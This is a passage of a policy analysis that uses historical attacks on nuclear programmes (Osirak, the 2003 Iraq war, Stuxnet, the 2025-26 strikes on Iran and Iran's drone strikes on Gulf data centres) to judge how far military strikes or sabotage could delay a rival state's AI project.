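Since 1941, states have repeatedly attacked foreign nuclear programmes whose progress they could only guess at, and historians later learned how far several of them had got. This record is the closest guide to what sabotage of an AI project might achieve, but it probably makes the attacker's task look easier than it would be, because a working bomb is a much clearer threshold than AGI.

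Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen times since 1941 that a state targeted nuclear facilities in a country without nuclear weapons. The earliest were Allied attacks on a heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway. A commando raid failed in 1942, and a large bombing raid in November 1943 set production back by only a few months. The Allies feared a German bomb, but German officials had concluded in 1942 that they could not build one in time to affect the war.

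### Osirak, 1981

Iraq bought the Osirak reactor from France in 1976. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for a bomb, and knew how a country might hide that purpose because it had done so with its own reactor at Dimona. Iraq had also sent hundreds of tanks against Israel in the 1973 war.

Israel was right that Saddam Hussein wanted nuclear weapons, which he privately told aides Iraq needed to confront Israel. But it was wrong about the danger from the Osirak reactor. As the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy* explains, French staff were to manage the reactor until 1989, international inspectors would visit regularly, and France could cut off the fuel. To make plutonium in secret, Iraq would have had to deceive all of them. Its nuclear programme was also in disarray, with two senior scientists arrested on Saddam's orders and the war with Iran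 using up his money.

Israel began with milder measures. It asked France to cancel the reactor sale, then tried to embarrass the French government in the press. In April 1979 explosions hit the French warehouse where the reactor core was awaiting shipment. Bombs went off at the offices of French and Italian suppliers, and assassins killed three scientists working on the project, but the work continued.

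Prime Minister Menachem Begin decided to bomb the reactor before it began operating, because a later attack might have released radiation. His deadline therefore depended on when the reactor would start and had little to do with how close Iraq was to a bomb. His deputy prime minister and his head of military intelligence were among those who questioned whether Iraq could build one. Begin overruled them, and on June 7, 1981 eight Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor.

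Iraq never rebuilt Osirak, but it started a secret uranium enrichment programme without French staff. Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak*, which draws on Iraqi sources, finds that the raid triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, but forced Iraq onto a slower, more difficult technical route. A decade later Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability. Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited* (2005) quotes a similar finding from the Duelfer report, the official American account of Iraq's weapons programmes, and also quotes the political scientist Dan Reiter, who thinks the raid may have hastened Iraq's progress.

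Fuhrmann is more favourable, and cites his research with Sarah Kreps as evidence that past strikes delayed their targets' weapons programmes. The disagreement is hard to settle because nobody knows what Iraq would have done if Israel had not struck the reactor. Still, after the strike Iraq moved from a route that probably would not have produced a bomb to one that nearly did.

Saddam interrupted that programme himself by invading Kuwait in 1990. American bombers then missed large parts of it, partly because the US did not know some of the sites existed. International inspectors found and dismantled what was left.

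### Iraq, 2003

The 2003 invasion of Iraq is the clearest example of a mistaken attack. An American intelligence estimate of October 2002 judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and would probably have a weapon between 2007 and 2009, or much sooner if it obtained fissile material abroad. The Duelfer report later found that Saddam had ended the programme in 1991 and made no concerted effort to restart it, so the invasion had no programme to set back. The war that followed killed nearly 4,500 American troops and well over 100,000 Iraqis.

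UN inspectors were already gathering better information before the invasion of Iraq. They had returned to the country in November 2002, and on March 7, 2003 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, said they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. Hans Blix, who led the search for chemical and biological weapons, said the remaining work would take months. The US and its allies invaded less than two weeks later.

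Waiting for such reports makes sense only if the attacker trusts them and can still attack after they arrive. The American government had reason to doubt both. It could not keep its army in Kuwait ready indefinitely, and a clean report was less reassuring than it should have been because Iraq had hidden a large programme from inspectors in the 1980s. Iraq's secrecy after the Osirak raid thus made a false alarm easier to believe 20 years later.

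### Who attacks and who holds back

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. The data supported their expectation that attacks were more likely when the two states had fought before, when the target was highly autocratic and when the two states' foreign policy interests diverged.

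The estimated effect of past violent conflict is 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. The true effect could plausibly range from about 0.9 to 4.8, so it is fairly clearly positive, but its size is uncertain. Fox and colleagues reran the analysis in 2020 with the original data and code and got the same figure. That rules out a calculation error, but it doesn't show that the pattern would hold for new cases, let alone for AI.

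Fuhrmann and Kreps also find that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation does not deter attackers. Kreps argues that the ambiguous period before AGI will be the most dangerous, and this finding makes her concern more serious. If the finding held for AI, threatening harsher consequences would do little to prevent an attack.

Several governments did hold back because of the consequences, however, as Fuhrmann's own survey shows.

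| Target | Who considered an attack | What stood in the way | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, early 1960s | United States | The military costs looked too high | China tested a bomb in 1964 |
| South Africa, 1970s | Soviet Union | The US would not help | South Africa built several bombs, then dismantled them |
| Pakistan, 1982–87 | India | Fear of international condemnation, among other things | Pakistan tested bombs in 1998 |
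| North Korea, 1994 | United States | The military costs, and a deal that froze the programme | The deal collapsed and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006 |

Indira Gandhi approved an attack on Pakistan, but India called it off at the last minute. The drawbacks of attacking may therefore matter most at the final step, after a government has drawn up its plans. There have been so few attacks that a statistical test could easily miss this effect.

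All four targets went on to get the bomb, so holding back did not prevent the crossing. But none of them has used it, and the governments that considered attacking have lived with the result for decades. So far, the loss from a crossing has been smaller than they feared. Nobody attacked South Africa's programme, and the danger there ended only after the crossing, when the country gave up its bombs.

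The record of attacks on nuclear programmes includes almost none on countries with nuclear weapons. Some American officials wanted to strike the Soviet Union in the 1950s, and the Soviet Union considered striking China in 1969, but neither country attacked. Iraq fired missiles towards Dimona during the 1991 war and missed. In Fuhrmann's survey, every strike on a state without nuclear weapons hit a non-democracy. The Chinese attack on American AI that IAPS examines would therefore be new in two ways, because the United States is a democracy and has nuclear weapons. An American attack on China would fit the pattern of non-democratic targets, but China also has nuclear weapons.

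### Early attacks last longer

*Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a 2011 Belfer Center policy brief by Braut-Hegghammer, suggests that the delay an attack causes depends on how advanced the programme is. The simplest case for waiting assumed the same delay whenever the attack came. A state with little more than a research programme may find rebuilding too expensive and struggle to find foreign suppliers. A state that already knows how to make its own nuclear material can rebuild faster, and an attack may persuade its leaders that they need a bomb to prevent the next one. For programmes between these two stages, the effects are mixed. Braut-Hegghammer presents this as a hypothesis, and there are very few cases to test it on.

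In a 2007 raid, Israel destroyed Syria's unfinished reactor at al Kibar. It had first asked the US to bomb the reactor, but President George W. Bush feared "severe blowback" and declined. Few leaders objected to the raid, and Syria bulldozed the remains. The Arms Control Association cites it as an example of how an attack can end a programme if the target lacks the scientific capacity to rebuild.

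If Braut-Hegghammer is right, attacks delay a project most when it is hardest to tell whether the project would ever have become dangerous. This strengthens the argument for early attack, but early attacks are also the most likely to be mistaken. She notes that states had generally attacked rivals suspected of seeking a nuclear option rather than rivals on the threshold of a weapon.

### Sabotage in Iran

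Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged uranium-enrichment centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant, is the best-documented act of covert sabotage against a nuclear programme. Most outside experts attribute it to the US and Israel, although neither has formally admitted it. According to Axelrod and Iliev, the worm temporarily disabled about 1,000 of the plant's 5,000 centrifuges and went undetected for 17 months.

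Stuxnet's effect was modest. Iran seems to have repaired the damage within two months, and Axelrod and Iliev put the total delay at about six months. If a danger has a 2% chance of passing by itself each month, as assumed earlier, it has about an 11% chance of passing during a six-month delay. It is also unclear how close Iran was to a weapon. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had halted its weapons programme in 2003 while continuing to enrich uranium.

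Stuxnet became known because its code accidentally escaped from Natanz. Axelrod and Iliev think the attackers may have given too little weight to this risk. The escape damaged an international norm against industrial sabotage and gave others a reason to improve their defences.

Iran soon launched cyberattacks of its own. One spread to 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, Saudi Arabia's state oil company, but did not reach the systems that control its infrastructure, and the company finished cleaning up within four days. Iran had hit back at a company in a third country, an easier target than the suspected attackers.

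Sabotage continued for more than a decade. Iran blamed Israel for an explosion at Natanz in 2020 and a blackout there in April 2021. Within days of the blackout, Iran began enriching uranium to 60%, much closer to the roughly 90% used in weapons.

The 2015 nuclear deal achieved far more than Stuxnet did. Under the deal, Iran cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,000 and gave up almost all its enriched uranium. Iran kept to those limits until 2019, when it began to breach them, a year after the US left the deal.

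In both Iraq and Iran, low-level disruption came before a large attack. Israel bombed Osirak two years after the explosions at the French warehouse. In Iran, 15 years passed between the discovery of Stuxnet and the first large strikes. Sabotage may have helped postpone those strikes, especially around 2012, when Israeli leaders were openly calling for them. The nuclear deal probably did more to delay them.

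The sequence doesn't prove that sabotage leads to war, because a government worried enough to sabotage a programme is also more likely to bomb it. But small attacks did not remove the motive for a larger one in either country, and the target's response sometimes strengthened it. For example, Iran's uranium enriched to 60% was one of the main reasons governments gave for alarm in 2025.

### The strikes on Iran since June 2025

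Israel began a 12-day bombing campaign against Iran on June 13, 2025, and the US joined it on June 22. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said that Iran could have a nuclear weapon within a year, perhaps within months. American intelligence agencies had told Congress in March that Iran was not building one.

Both claims could be true because they were about different things. American analysts estimated how long Iran would need to build a bomb once it decided to, and Netanyahu's figure in months was the same kind of estimate. The Straits Times' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear programme, sources say* (2026) puts the American estimate at three to six months before the strikes and nine months to a year afterwards. That implies a setback of three to nine months, even though the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating.

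A short delay can be worse than none if the attack makes the target more determined. Suppose Iran needs five months to build a bomb and has a 1% chance each month of deciding to start. The chance that it has a bomb within two years is about 17%. If an attack raises the time needed to 11 months, the chance falls to about 12%. But if the attack also doubles the monthly chance of a decision to 2%, the chance of a bomb rises to about 23%. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that the attacker has to estimate the target's reaction as well as the damage.

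The US and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026, in a war that President Trump said was necessary to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. Two months later, the estimate of how long Iran would need to build one had not changed. This was partly because American forces had concentrated on conventional targets, and some analysts think few important nuclear sites remained that were easy and safe to destroy.

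Bloomberg's *UN nuclear inspectors see no evidence Iran repaired US-bombed sites* (2026) reports that the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the UN Security Council in October that the agency had seen no attempt to repair the damaged facilities since June 2025. Tulsi Gabbard, the former director of national intelligence, gave Congress a similar assessment earlier in the year. If they are right, the nuclear case for the 2026 war was weak. The administration has given other reasons for the war, including Iran's growing missile force and the prospect that Israel would attack first.

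The absence of repairs is only limited reassurance, because inspectors cannot see most of the programme. Before June 2025 they visited Iranian facilities almost daily. The strikes wrecked the machines that enriched Iran's uranium, but according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026), the IAEA now cannot verify the location or condition of 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which would be enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

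Inspectors also know little about newer sites. Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan on June 12, 2025, the day before Israel attacked, and has never let inspectors in. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a confidential report of November 13 in which the agency expressed growing concern about the plant. Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) reports similar alarm over a site called Pickaxe Mountain, which Trump has repeatedly threatened to strike.

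Braut-Hegghammer warned in 2011 that attacking an advanced nuclear programme like Iran's could accelerate it and drive it underground. Iran has become more secretive, as she warned it might, but there is no public evidence that it has decided to build a bomb. The strikes increased the estimated time Iran would need to build one, but left the US much less able to tell whether it had started.

Iran has a reason to keep inspectors out, because the attacks of 2025 and 2026 both followed IAEA findings. Its government accuses the US and Israel of using the inspectors' authority as cover for military strikes, and argues that it need not accept full monitoring while under threat of attack. Iraq's Osirak reactor was also under international inspection when Israel bombed it. This is a problem for the AI inspections that Hendrycks and colleagues propose. A developer might refuse them if it thought they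 would help a rival choose targets, and a suspicious rival might not believe a clean result.

The strikes do not seem to have made Iran more willing to compromise either. Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026) describes an American assessment from July that further strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's position and that the two countries were stuck between peace and war.

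### Iran's strikes on Amazon data centres

Iran retaliated for the 2026 attack by striking data centres and other targets. On March 1 its drones damaged three Amazon sites in the Gulf. According to AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf states, drones hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates directly, and a strike near the third, in Bahrain, damaged equipment and cut power. Another strike in April disrupted the Bahrain operation. Debris from an intercepted drone or missile also damaged an Oracle building in Dubai.

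The attacks affected people who had nothing to do with the war. The Tony Blair Institute's *Iran's Attacks on Digital Infrastructure* (2026) reports that banking apps stopped working across the UAE. It also notes that such attacks cost little compared with facilities worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

AGSI describes the recovery in Bahrain as prolonged, but the length of an outage at a cloud site is a poor measure of how long a similar strike would delay an AI project. If a developer lost a training site, the delay would depend on how soon it could find equivalent computing power elsewhere and how much work it had saved.

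Iran's motive also had little to do with any decisive threshold. Brookings reports that Iranian state media said the Bahrain facility supported American military and intelligence operations. Elisa Ewers of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026), thinks Iran wanted to show that fighting it directly would have serious consequences. Faye Simanjuntak of the Asia Society notes that at the end of March, Iran's Revolutionary Guards declared 18 American companies in the Gulf "legitimate targets" because they suspected the companies of supporting American intelligence.

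Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, thinks Iran's strikes were meant to create hesitation about the UAE's plans for AI infrastructure but failed to do so. Even on his reading, Iran was trying to discourage investment in a neighbour, not to stop a project it thought was close to AGI.

Iran was already at war with the US and Israel and had suffered much of the retaliation that would normally deter a government, so it risked little further retaliation by launching one more attack. The main lesson for AI may be that a war fought for other reasons would remove much of what protects data centres.

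### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Iran's missing uranium is the closest parallel in the nuclear record to a trained AI model, because it is portable and can outlast the plant that made it. But unlike a model, which a developer can copy to many places, each kilogram of uranium exists in only one place, so another state can still seize, destroy or buy it. An attack on a data centre could delay the next model or limit how many people use the current one, but it could not erase a model that was backed up elsewhere. An attacker that fears a particular model would therefore have to act before training ended, when outsiders know least about what the model can do.

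Computing work, unlike a reactor, can also be moved to another site. Fuhrmann notes that Iraq and Syria each depended on one main facility when Israel attacked, whereas Iran had at least six that an attacker would probably need to destroy. AI may be closer to Iran's case. Brookings observes that training is much less tied to a location than serving customers, who want quick answers from a nearby site. A company that loses one of five equal data centres loses a fifth of its computing power, but it can move its most important work to the other four and delay less urgent work.

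A project that needed one very large cluster would be more exposed than the five-site example suggests, since Brookings describes the largest training clusters as costly and slow to replace. Experts told Axios that American national security agencies have little spare capacity to replace lost computing power, particularly in wartime.

Firms own most AI projects, and sabotage might discourage a firm more easily than a government. Saddam answered the Osirak raid by spending more on a bomb, but a company's investors, insurers and customers could push it to abandon a dangerous line of work or move it to another country. The firm's government might also take over the project, fund its protection and make it secret. The attacker would then have turned a commercial project into a national one, much as Israel's raid turned a disorganised Iraqi effort into a determined one. That would be worse for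 the attacker, and governments that see AI as central to their security seem unlikely to leave an attacked company to cope alone.

The public record of attacks on nuclear programmes also leaves out any that nobody noticed. Stuxnet became known because its code spread outside Natanz. If it hadn't, Iranian engineers might have gone on blaming faulty machines. Other covert operations could have worked better than Stuxnet and never been discovered, so the small effects in the public record may understate what low-level disruption can do.

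Sabotage of AI could be even harder to recognise. Axelrod and Iliev cite an average of 312 days before attacks that use previously unknown software flaws are detected. An operation hidden for that long would outlast the average seven-month gap between Chinese and American models. It might also leave little evidence, because investigators would have nothing obvious to examine in a model that is slightly worse than it should have been, as they would with a damaged centrifuge.
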